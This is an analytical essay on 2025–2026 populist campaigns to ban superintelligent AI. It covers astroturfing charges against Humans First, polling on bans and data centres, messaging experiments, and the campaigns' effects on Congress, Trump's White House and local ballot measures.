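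Few of the outlets covering this dispute are disinterested. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, and Transformer disclosed this in its article. Schachtel is a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, which is on the other side of the argument. The New York Times, whose report in the Miami Herald also traced Humans First to the Center, has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. But all three agree on who started Humans First, so that fact does not depend on any one source.

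### Who came to the protests

Transformer's reporter spent 18 July with more than 30 people protesting against CoreWeave's planned data centre in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Those interviewed included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. None of them seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name.

Renee Spaziani, who helped organise the event, learned from a journalist only that day that Kremer had been involved in the January 6 rally. Local residents had already been going to council meetings and holding small demonstrations. Spaziani said she joined the national protest after seeing an advertisement on Facebook, but there is no record of Humans First paying for one. The group had posted about the protest on social media and invited local groups to sign up.

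The Kenilworth protest is one of many, but it makes the accusation of a fake crowd hard to believe. Logan Dobson of the consulting firm Targeted Victory had claimed, apparently wrongly, that some protesters in Humans First's photographs were AI-generated. The Kenilworth protesters were not asking for a ban on superintelligence, and if they came to stop a local building project, they were not following Kremer either. Her claim to speak for them would then be weaker than protests in 37 states suggest.

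Before the march, some progressives emailed Spaziani to ask whether Humans First supported white nationalism and immigration raids. Unlike Andreessen, they were more concerned about the group's chair than its sponsors.

The people in Manhattan also brought their own concerns. An engineering student feared for entry-level jobs, and a therapist had patients who took their problems to chatbots. One man came because he had read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The town hall may have attracted more people who shared his fears than the data-centre protests did, since its organisers told the audience that AI could kill everyone.

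### Groups that name their founders and sponsors

Humans in Control is much closer to the campaign for a prohibition. It wants an international agreement that bans developing superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. Vael Gates founded the group in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over in August. Paid staff train volunteers, who then recruit their own teams, mostly in states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries.

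Humans in Control's donor page calls it a "nonpartisan grassroots movement", though paid staff started it. Its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum is more modest, saying that people have proved willing to take part but that it is too early to know whether their teams will carry on without close direction from staff. Whether they do is a fairer test of a grassroots movement than who first funded it, and neither Humans in Control nor Humans First has passed that test yet.

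The group takes donations from employees of leading AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. The rule addresses a suspicion opposite to Schachtel's, that effective altruism has grown too close to these companies. Williams (2026) argues this in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* and says humanists should lead instead. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes accusations of alarmism and cult-like behaviour. A campaign that takes money from effective altruists can therefore seem hostile to the AI industry to some people and complicit with it to others.

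Groups in this field often have donors before they have members. Sapiens First, which plans non-violent direct action aimed at local politicians, has asked for a grant to cover nine months of costs. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, an alliance of more than 50 organisations, uses the slogan "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." and lists the businessman Frank McCourt and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute among its founders. In February the Future of Life Institute (2026) publicly announced its own advertising and advocacy campaign, Protect What's Human, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each of several states.

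Safety groups also pay people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a gathering of online creators in Berkeley at the end of the Frame Fellowship. For eight weeks, fellows had to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

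Paying established creators has brought ControlAI, a British nonprofit, far more views than its own YouTube channel has. All the videos on that channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The sponsorship did not secure the agreement of Hank Green, the show's star, who said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. Creators who name their sponsor are selling advertising, not posing as a spontaneous movement. Fellowships carry a greater risk of seeming spontaneous, because viewers may not connect a creator's new interest in AI with the programme that required it.

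### What happens when people learn about a sponsor

Experiments suggest that astroturfing can damage trust when it is exposed. Lock and Seele gave participants short descriptions of lobbying campaigns, some with a sponsor posing as a grassroots group and some with genuine grassroots lobbying. Participants associated the astroturfing organisation with manipulation and found it barely trustworthy or authentic, especially if they thought the practice was common. Walker and Le (2022) conclude in *Poisoning the Well* that astroturfing harms trust in advocacy organisations, which people usually see as authentic agents of those they represent.

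A hidden sponsor may still influence public opinion. DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* describes an experiment in which Charles Cho and colleagues built fake websites about global warming, some styled as astroturf groups and others as grassroots ones, and tested them on more than 200 undergraduates. Students who used the astroturf sites became less certain about the causes of global warming.

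These results apply only partly to Humans First. Participants in Lock and Seele's experiment judged a clear case of deception, whereas Humans First has a disclosed founder, a disclosed loan of unknown size and real protesters. The experiment also measured trust in an organisation, and someone who distrusts Humans First can still oppose a nearby data centre.

### Did the sponsorship do any harm?

There is little sign that the accusations hurt the campaign with voters. The protests spread after the accusations appeared, and Transformer found that the criticism was mostly confined to X and private conversations in Washington, so most voters have probably never heard it. In September senior officials attacked effective altruism directly, and the Pentagon's slogan was "Americanism, not effective altruism". Yet Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to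 Trump's AI villain* that anti-AI feeling seemed to have grown since the attacks began, and cited a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The summer's AI accidents may explain that growth better than anything campaigners or officials said, and the poll did not ask about Humans First.

Journalists also paid little attention to the charge. The Washington Examiner, which had aired it in May, called Humans First "a conservative group" in its July article *What to know about upcoming national day of protest against data centers*. Plautz even described Kremer as the founder. In September, Fox News Radio devoted a programme to the group's case, *Nonprofit Wants Guardrails and a 'Humans First' Approach to A.I* (Toldi, 2026).

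In Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), a source said that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence" at the White House, and conservative outlets were disavowing the group as astroturf. The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, replied that the president would eventually understand what his base wanted. Sponsorship gave officials one reason to ignore Kremer, but Trump also wanted more data centres and feared losing ground to China. He would probably have resisted a campaign against data centres whoever had paid for it.

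Republicans facing elections took the anger itself seriously. *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in an August memo, the party's Senate campaign committee called support for data centres an "anchor" on its campaign in Ohio. The industry evidently took the anger seriously too, since the group Build American AI launched a campaign for data centres in battleground states that month (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). Leicht had predicted that officials would discount public support once they learned that donors had helped to organise it. So far, most of the officials who have done so already opposed regulation.

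The sponsorship probably did the most harm inside Humans First. If Transformer is right that the accusations helped push the group into its April rebranding, they also contributed to the loss of the left-wing half of its coalition and the man who came up with its name.

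## Do populist messages persuade the public?

The protesters in Kenilworth opposed their data centre before Humans First invited them to join a national day of protest, so they are poor evidence that a populist message can change which side people take. A message may also persuade people by changing how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues (its salience), or whether they act on it.

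A retired teacher might tell a pollster that she supports a ban on superintelligence, then vote based on grocery prices and never write to her senator. Campaigners already have her support, but to put pressure on Congress, they need her to base her vote on the ban or write to her senator about it.

A message that changes people's attitudes may not change what they do. In two experiments with 14,779 people, researchers had AI chatbots try to persuade participants to change their views, sign real petitions or give to charity. The chatbots raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that changes in attitude and behaviour were linked. A campaign that tests its slogans only by asking people whether they agree could therefore choose slogans that don't lead people to act.

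### How many Americans want a ban?

In September 2026, just after Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, the progressive firm Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters about it. The progressive news site Common Dreams reported that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the proposal. Later that month, Bryson Gillette, which had conducted the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, asked 1,000 registered voters about AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything". *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that most opposed letting companies build it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

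Other pollsters offered people a middle option, and many chose it. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% of a national sample of adults said American AI companies should slow down, the most popular of four options. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

The clearest evidence on wording comes from a June poll, taken before most of the summer's AI accidents. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. One policy would ban any system more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. Voters chose first between this temporary ban and no regulation, then between the ban and mandatory safety standards.

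| What people were asked about | The alternative | Share on the stricter side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not building AI smarter than humans until companies can show they control it | Disagreeing | **82%** | AI Policy Institute |
| A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Opposing the proposal | **68%** | Common Dreams |
| A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | No regulation | **63%** | AI Policy Institute |
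| Companies building superintelligent AI | Not opposing it | **58%** | Mousicos |
| Stopping development of powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | Three other options, including slowing down | **30%** | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's | Mandatory safety standards | **21%** | AI Policy Institute |

The same people answered both questions about the same temporary ban, and support fell by 42 points when they were offered a better alternative. The AI Policy Institute concludes that people who chose the ban were mostly rejecting an unregulated industry. That is probably right, but the 66% who preferred standards did not necessarily oppose banning superintelligence. The pollsters described standards that would prevent AI from evading human control, so voters who feared that outcome could reasonably choose them. The proposed ban was also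 broader than a ban on superintelligence, because it would have stopped any improvement on current models.

The 82% figure probably overstates support, because some people agree with almost any reasonable statement a pollster reads to them, and this one mentioned no downsides. Still, only 8% disagreed with it, and it is the closest of the six to the scientific condition in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Figures for American support for a prohibition range from 21% to 82%.

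Opposition to data centres fell less when rules were offered. 57% preferred no local data centre to one without AI-specific rules. When the data centre came with rules on safety and help for workers, 38% still preferred not to have one. That 19-point fall is large, but less than half the fall for the ban on more powerful AI. Residents may object to noise or electricity bills, which rules about AI would not change.

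These results also suggest that opponents could weaken a popular campaign for a ban by offering standards instead. Campaigners would then have to persuade voters that standards would fail, and distrust of the companies might help. In the same survey, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and mandatory review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. A populist can tell these voters that an industry rich enough to influence Congress will write its own rules. No pollster seems to have tested that argument on people who had just chosen standards over a ban.

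### How far the parties differ

The samples in these polls vary in quality. The AI Policy Institute polled volunteers from online panels and adjusted the results to match the electorate. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, uses a randomly sampled panel, which gives less weight to people who like surveys. Its September poll of 2,140 adults did not ask about a ban. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% of them thought AI was developing too quickly, a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% wanted it to be faster.

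Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think AI was moving too fast (76% to 54%). That may be a recent change. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but Democrats went from the more trusting party to the more worried one after Trump returned to office and embraced the industry. A campaign whose best-known speaker is Bernie Sanders could widen the gap.

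The partisan gap is smaller on control of the technology. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on the environment and competition with other countries. In the June survey, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Republicans were more likely to support export controls (72% to 61%), and Democrats were more likely to support coordinating standards with allies (55% to 49%). Voters in the two parties were therefore closer to each other than Sanders and Bannon were in their speeches about China.

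### Does distrust of the companies lead to support for a ban?

In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3% had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Trust was slightly lower still in 2023 and 2024, so the populist campaigns of 2026 cannot have created most of the distrust.

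Distrust of technology companies crosses party lines. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority. Common Dreams reported that 81% of Democrats and independents and 74% of Republicans thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Some Britons express similar distrust. A former teacher in Lancashire told researchers for Diffusion's *UK Compass*, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." The study, which combined focus groups with a survey of 2,774 adults, found strong support for more active regulation.

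A speaker who attacks technology billionaires will find a sympathetic audience, but most of that audience agreed already. The attack helps a campaign only if it leads people who distrust the companies to support a ban. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found a reason to doubt that it does. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. People who saw AI as risky or knew more about it were more likely to want regulation. Trust in technology firms made no significant difference, nor did political ideology.

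This suggests that evidence of danger builds more support for regulation than resentment of the companies does. But it is only a correlation, and the survey asked whether AI "requires regulation", which most people in all seven countries agreed it does. Distrust might matter more for a harder question, such as whether to ban a profitable product. It might also help later, when supporters of regulation have to decide whether to accept a company's promises.

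Lundgren and Tallberg also compared an elite, defined as people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs, with everyone else. The elite put somewhat less weight on safety relative to innovation, but insisted more strongly that governments, not technology firms, should be in charge. These results give some support to the populist claim that ordinary people are more worried than the elite, but not to the claim that ordinary people are more opposed to leaving decisions to companies.

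*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two older surveys that show a sharper contrast. Both used wording from the 2023 expert statement to ask whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 national poll, 70% agreed, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The surveys differed in timing and setting, so education may not explain the gap.

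Distrust of one elite does not produce trust in its opponents. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither. A politician who wants to rally the public against billionaires has to overcome the suspicion that politicians are on the billionaires' side.

In another Quinnipiac question, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. People evidently find a human villain easier to fear, which seems to favour the populist version, but the humans they had in mind may have been hackers, terrorists or foreign governments. Someone who mainly fears those groups might want Americans to control the most powerful AI, which is an argument against a ban that binds only America.

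### How much the issue matters to people

In the 2025 Seismic poll of more than 10,000 people in five countries, extinction ranked last among concerns about AI. Respondents worried most about AI replacing human relationships, followed by job losses. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) concludes that campaigners should win public support by starting with harms of this kind, including damage to mental health, and that this would make regulation more likely.

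The newer polls make that ranking less discouraging for people who want to talk about extinction, though they do not overturn it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 38% of Americans were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But Quinnipiac conducted its poll after the summer's AI accidents. If Seismic repeated its exercise now, extinction might rank higher, but so might jobs.

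Neither poll compares AI with the cost of living, immigration or health care, which is the comparison that matters in an election. The 74% of voters in the June survey who expected AI to become a more important political issue were predicting what other people would care about, and many of them may not have planned to vote on it themselves. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported the same mood in October, but people can think AI is bad for society without changing their vote over it.

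Anger is a better sign that people may act. The share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers. Half described themselves as worried, as did 48% of people who use AI every day. The rise in anger coincided with the spread of populist campaigns, but also with layoffs, data-centre disputes and several frightening accidents, and the polling trend alone cannot show how much each contributed.

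### Experiments with messages about AI

To measure a message's effect, researchers have to assign it at random. The Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, published such a trial in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to search for a flattering result afterwards.

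| Harm | Score for willingness to act |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | **100** |
| Lost jobs | **58** |
| Damage to relationships | **38** |
| Human extinction | **14** |

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores each harm relative to the most effective one. Extinction's score of 14 would then mean that it did much worse than the environment, not that 14% of readers were ready to act. The researchers measured some behaviour as well as intentions, and by the end of the study more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

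Job loss is near the top of most lists of worries about AI, but it came well behind the environment here. People may feel that they can stop a building project but that automation is too large to fight. Extinction may make readers feel even more helpless, just as the threat of nuclear war made the disarmament activists Benford studied feel helpless.

The result is awkward for supporters of a ban. The message that moved the most people to act is about water, power and land, and its natural demand is a halt to data centres. Campaigners who use it may therefore build a movement that wants something other than a ban on superintelligence, which is the goal drift that Leicht predicted. Nobody has shown that people who act on the environment later act on superintelligence, as John Sherman hopes they will.

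The trial has other limits. It compared harms and was not designed to test whether blaming billionaires for them would have made a difference. It did not cover children's use of AI companions, which many campaigners consider their strongest subject. News also affected the answers. Comments about child safety surged in the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with Musk's chatbot Grok peaked. The readers were British, and the ranking may not hold in the United States, which has a different government and history of protest.

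*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on Manifund, a site where donors support charitable projects, seeks funding for message tests. It acknowledges that messages which work in controlled settings may fail to mobilise anyone outside them, and plans to reduce this risk by testing several framings on different groups. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a related problem in an earlier trial, in which Facebook users saw randomly assigned advertisements for local talks by Extinction Rebellion, a protest group. Focus groups had said they preferred polite requests, but blunt exhortations did better in the trial. Pictures of climate damage also did better than pictures of protests.

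That trial is mildly encouraging for campaigners who like strong language, since people underestimated how well they would respond to it. However, the trial tested a call to act rather than an attack on an elite, and it measured clicks on an advertisement, which take less effort than going to the talk.

Real-world events are consistent with the British trial. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. At around the same time, a petition against a single proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing is much easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the petition's relative support, but the petitioners also got what they wanted, as the project did not go ahead.

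In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This counts against O'Sullivan's claim that talk of superintelligence distracts the public from what existing systems do. It doesn't settle whether such talk distracts legislators, who don't have time to address every problem.

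### Experiments with populist rhetoric

Political scientists have studied populist language on other subjects for much longer. *The Effects of Populism as a Social Identity Frame on Persuasion and Mobilisation* (Bos et al., 2020) reports an experiment with 7,286 people in 15 countries. Participants read an invented news item about falling purchasing power. Different versions blamed politicians, immigrants, both, or nobody for the harm to ordinary people.

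The version that blamed politicians was the most persuasive, and adding immigrants as a second culprit did not make it more persuasive. Populist messages also mobilised people more easily if they felt that their own group was getting less than it deserved. If blaming technology billionaires works like blaming politicians, the "AI oligarchs" of the Sanders campaign are a reasonable target, and the message should do best among people who already feel cheated by the economy. But the participants were shown an unfamiliar story with no opposing arguments.

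Two American studies tested populist language against alternatives in conjoint experiments. In this kind of experiment, researchers show people pairs of invented options, such as two candidates or two policies, and ask them to pick one from each pair. A computer randomly assigns each option's features. If people choose options with a certain feature more often, that feature must be the reason, because the other features vary by chance.

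The survey by Lundgren and Tallberg included a conjoint experiment in which people had to choose between two invented proposals for regulating AI, so the average proposal was chosen 50% of the time. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first roughly 56% of the time and those that put innovation first roughly 44% of the time, a gap of 12 points.

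If the choices were votes, a proposal that switched its priority from innovation to safety would go from about 440 votes in 1,000 to about 560, averaged over all the opponents it might face. The margin would be wider in a direct contest between the two priorities. If half of the safety-first proposals faced another safety-first proposal, that half must have won 50% of the time on average. The other half must then have won about 62% of the time to bring the overall figure up to 56%, so safety would beat innovation by about 620 votes to 380.

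The choice between governments and companies made only about a quarter as much difference, or about 30 votes in 1,000. Preferences also varied by country. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese preferred governments, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. An argument that assumes people want the companies controlled would be easier to make in Britain than in Brazil. International rules were more popular than national ones in five of the countries, but not in the United States or China, the two countries whose agreement a treaty on superintelligence would need most. Americans had no clear preference, and the Chinese preferred national rules.

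In *The (In)effectiveness of Populist Rhetoric*, Dai and Kustov used the same method on American campaign messages, varying candidates' policies and whether they used populist language. Populist features such as attacks on the elite had no detectable effect on which candidate people chose, either singly or in combination. In *Populism and Candidate Support in the US*, Silva, Neuner and Wratil separated candidates' populist claims from the left-wing or right-wing positions that usually come with them, and likewise found that the positions mattered more than the claims.

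These results are less contradictory than they seem because the studies measured different things. Bos and colleagues measured how people respond to a single populist message. The American researchers measured how people choose between candidates when they also know the candidates' policies. Blame can make a complaint more convincing but lose its influence once voters have policies to compare.

The American studies could reassure supporters of a ban, even though the results are unfavorable to populists. If policies matter more than rhetoric, a candidate who backs a popular restriction on AI should gain votes with plain language too, and has little reason to risk offending technologists with populist language. This assumes that voters care enough about the policy to notice it. Populist language might help with that by getting a candidate onto television or making a dull subject feel like a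 fight. A conjoint experiment cannot detect this effect because it forces everyone to pay attention.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to compare populist wording for a ban on superintelligence with other wording. Polls show that many people support restrictions and distrust the companies, but the pollsters did not vary who was blamed. The British trial varied the harm described. Studies of populist rhetoric mostly concern candidates, or politicians blamed for economic troubles. Their findings may not apply to an oligarch who warns that his own product might kill everyone.

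A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show four groups the same proposed law, the first with the expert warning, the second with the national security argument, the third with the attack on billionaires, and the fourth with no message. They would then ask participants whether they support the law and how they rank AI against other issues, and ask them to do something that takes a little effort, such as calling a congressional office.

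The sample would need to be larger than in most of these polls. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 65% to 70%, at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group. To detect a two-point rise, they would need about 9,000 in each. Differences in support may well be that small, because so few people oppose restrictions. When 8% of voters disagree with a statement, a message can convert at most that 8%. Messages have much more room to change how strongly the other 92% feel and whether they act.

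The researchers would also have to choose a speaker. Republicans might reject an argument from Sanders that they would accept from Bannon, and some Democrats would do the reverse. Both groups might agree with the same words if they came from an anonymous paragraph on a survey site, as they do in most experiments. The researchers would then have to let opponents reply by promising new medicines, warning about China, or proposing mandatory standards as a reasonable alternative, since the June survey found that offering such standards could turn a large majority for a ban into a small minority.

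## Has the pressure moved elected officials and the White House?

Since July 2025, opponents of the AI industry have won some important fights in Washington and many small ones in towns and counties, but none of those wins was a vote to prohibit superintelligence. No controlled experiment can test how a populist campaign affects officials, so anyone judging its effect has to compare what campaigners demanded with what officials did, and then consider what else could explain the officials' actions.

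### The 99–1 vote of July 2025

The first big fight was over preemption, where federal law overrides or blocks state laws. Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill, and campaigners wanted it out. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

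The moratorium had looked safe a day earlier, when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, its main Republican critic, agreed with its champion, Ted Cruz of Texas, to cut it to five years and exempt some laws that protect children and artists. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that the conservative lawyer Mike Davis then took over the first hour of Bannon's *War Room*, attacked the deal as "AI amnesty" for technology companies, and got listeners to contact their senators. By Davis's count, 3,000 people made a total of 9,000 contacts. Privately, Bannon offered Blackburn his audience's support if she dropped the deal, and Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. That evening Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying that it could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

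The campaign had to change only about two votes, far fewer than the margin suggests. All 47 Democrats and two Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, were against the moratorium, so its opponents needed two more votes. Blackburn supplied one and Susan Collins, a moderate from Maine, the other. Almost everyone else, including Cruz, followed once the moratorium was doomed. The lone dissenter, Thom Tillis, was voting against all amendments on principle, according to *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*.

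Davis's 3,000 callers average only 60 per state, but small numbers of callers can matter. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), the political scientists Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole describe an experiment in which constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Anti-bullying bills have few opponents, so the effect may be smaller when a rich industry is on the other side.

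Many others were pressing senators at the same time. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the moratorium's opponents. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reported opposition from more than 100 groups that campaign for consumers and children. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would give such companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

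Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a legal analysis by LawAI, a research group, which warned that Cruz's exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders that Monday, the day Bannon and Davis were on the phone. Blackburn had accepted the deal believing it protected children and musicians, and withdrew after learning that it might not. Her office denied that Bannon had persuaded her. Transformer considered the vote more a victory for anti-tech groups than for AI safety, and guessed that a moratorium covering only rules against extreme risks would have passed.

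The strongest testimony for the populist explanation comes from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, who had first proposed the moratorium. He told reporters that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans was "the differentiating factor", according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Unlike Bannon and Davis, Thierer had little reason to exaggerate their influence. Populist pressure probably helped shift the last Republican votes, although those senators had other good reasons to change their positions. The moratorium's defeat is the clearest case of such pressure changing a federal decision on AI.

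### Preemption after the vote

House leaders tried again in December 2025, through the annual defence bill, and gave up after an outcry from much the same coalition. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* reports that Trump had endorsed the attempt. In July he had said nothing specific about the moratorium, as Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) noted, so his silence might have freed Republicans to oppose it. The December defeat makes that explanation less likely, though the comparison isn't perfect because a defence bill, unlike the July budget bill, normally needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. Some Republicans also objected on principle. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming told Semafor that she wanted a federal minimum which states could exceed.

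Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. The following July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says neither the president nor the commission has that power.

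After Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the state backed down before any court had ruled. In May 2026 it replaced the act with a law that mostly requires notices. The campaigners who won the July 2025 vote had preserved the states' freedom to regulate, but their win did not protect any particular state law.

The pressure also produced few new laws in the states where Bannon's audience is strongest. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that more states were regulating AI despite the president's warning. But Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* reported that bills in Republican-led states often stalled even though safety concerns persisted. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia expected to try again the next year with a stronger bill.

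In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a compromise bill. It would block state laws on AI development for three years and, in return, require the leading developers to undergo audits twice a year. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times (*Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

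The two representatives' FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from adding new duties for developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed that states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. In a little over five months she had moved from freezing state laws to treating federal law as a minimum. But Democrats had just won the House, so she could also demand more than in June. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan reads the election as a vote for guardrails that Democrats should deliver before 2028.

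### The letter from Trump's allies

In May 2026, Humans First organised a letter that went further than the July campaign, calling on the government to vet powerful models as seriously as it vets nuclear systems and aviation. "We must have mandatory testing and government approval", Bannon told Axios. The prevailing view in the White House was the opposite, and even officials who favoured testing had backed away from requiring approval.

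By June Trump had signed an order on oversight. Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which summarises a Washington Post report, calls it "pared-back". Amy Kremer still claimed it as a win. She presumably saw it as better than nothing, but a pared-back order seems to fall short of the compulsory approval she had asked for.

It isn't clear that the letter produced even that much. The White House was already considering tighter rules because more powerful models were on the way, and Kremer's coalition had been arguing with David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, about how strictly to regulate models' ability to hack computers. The OpenAI accident that became public in July came too late to explain the order. The White House had revised an executive order in 2025 after a backlash from Trump's base, which is a sign that the base had some influence. On this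 evidence, right-wing populists could get a document amended more easily than get their own demand adopted.

### Limits on data centres

Residents who oppose a data centre want a council to refuse a permit or a state to stop construction. They have had more success than anyone else in the movement. In November the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

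These votes could affect the companies more than anything Congress has done. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned short-term moratoriums might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Elon Musk said that data centres in space were starting to look appealing.

Still, few of the voters were probably thinking mainly about superintelligence. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, many people said they would refuse a local data centre even if it came with rules on AI. Anger at billionaires may have led some people to vote, but nobody has measured how many would have voted without it.

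The local campaigns also had the advantage that voters in many towns and counties can decide a question themselves. The United States has no national ballot initiative, so supporters of a federal ban have to persuade legislators.

### Trump's refusal and the voluntary accord

At the Pro-Human Assembly in September 2026, Sanders called on Trump to negotiate a treaty with China. Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law. "This is going to have to be executive action," he said, according to Stan's *“Hit the brakes”: Sanders and Bannon unite on AI* (2026). Trump rejected both a treaty and strict oversight. His resistance also put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Associated Press' *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon talk* reported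 that company chiefs wanted a slowdown while the president wanted to accelerate.

At that moment, the most powerful opponent of regulation was an elected populist, and several technology billionaires were asking him for more regulation. This is awkward for a campaign that blames those billionaires.

Trump signed an accord with AI companies on 29 September. Its commitments are voluntary, so Bannon got some executive action but not the mandatory testing he wanted, and Sanders got neither a pause nor a ban. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum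 standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

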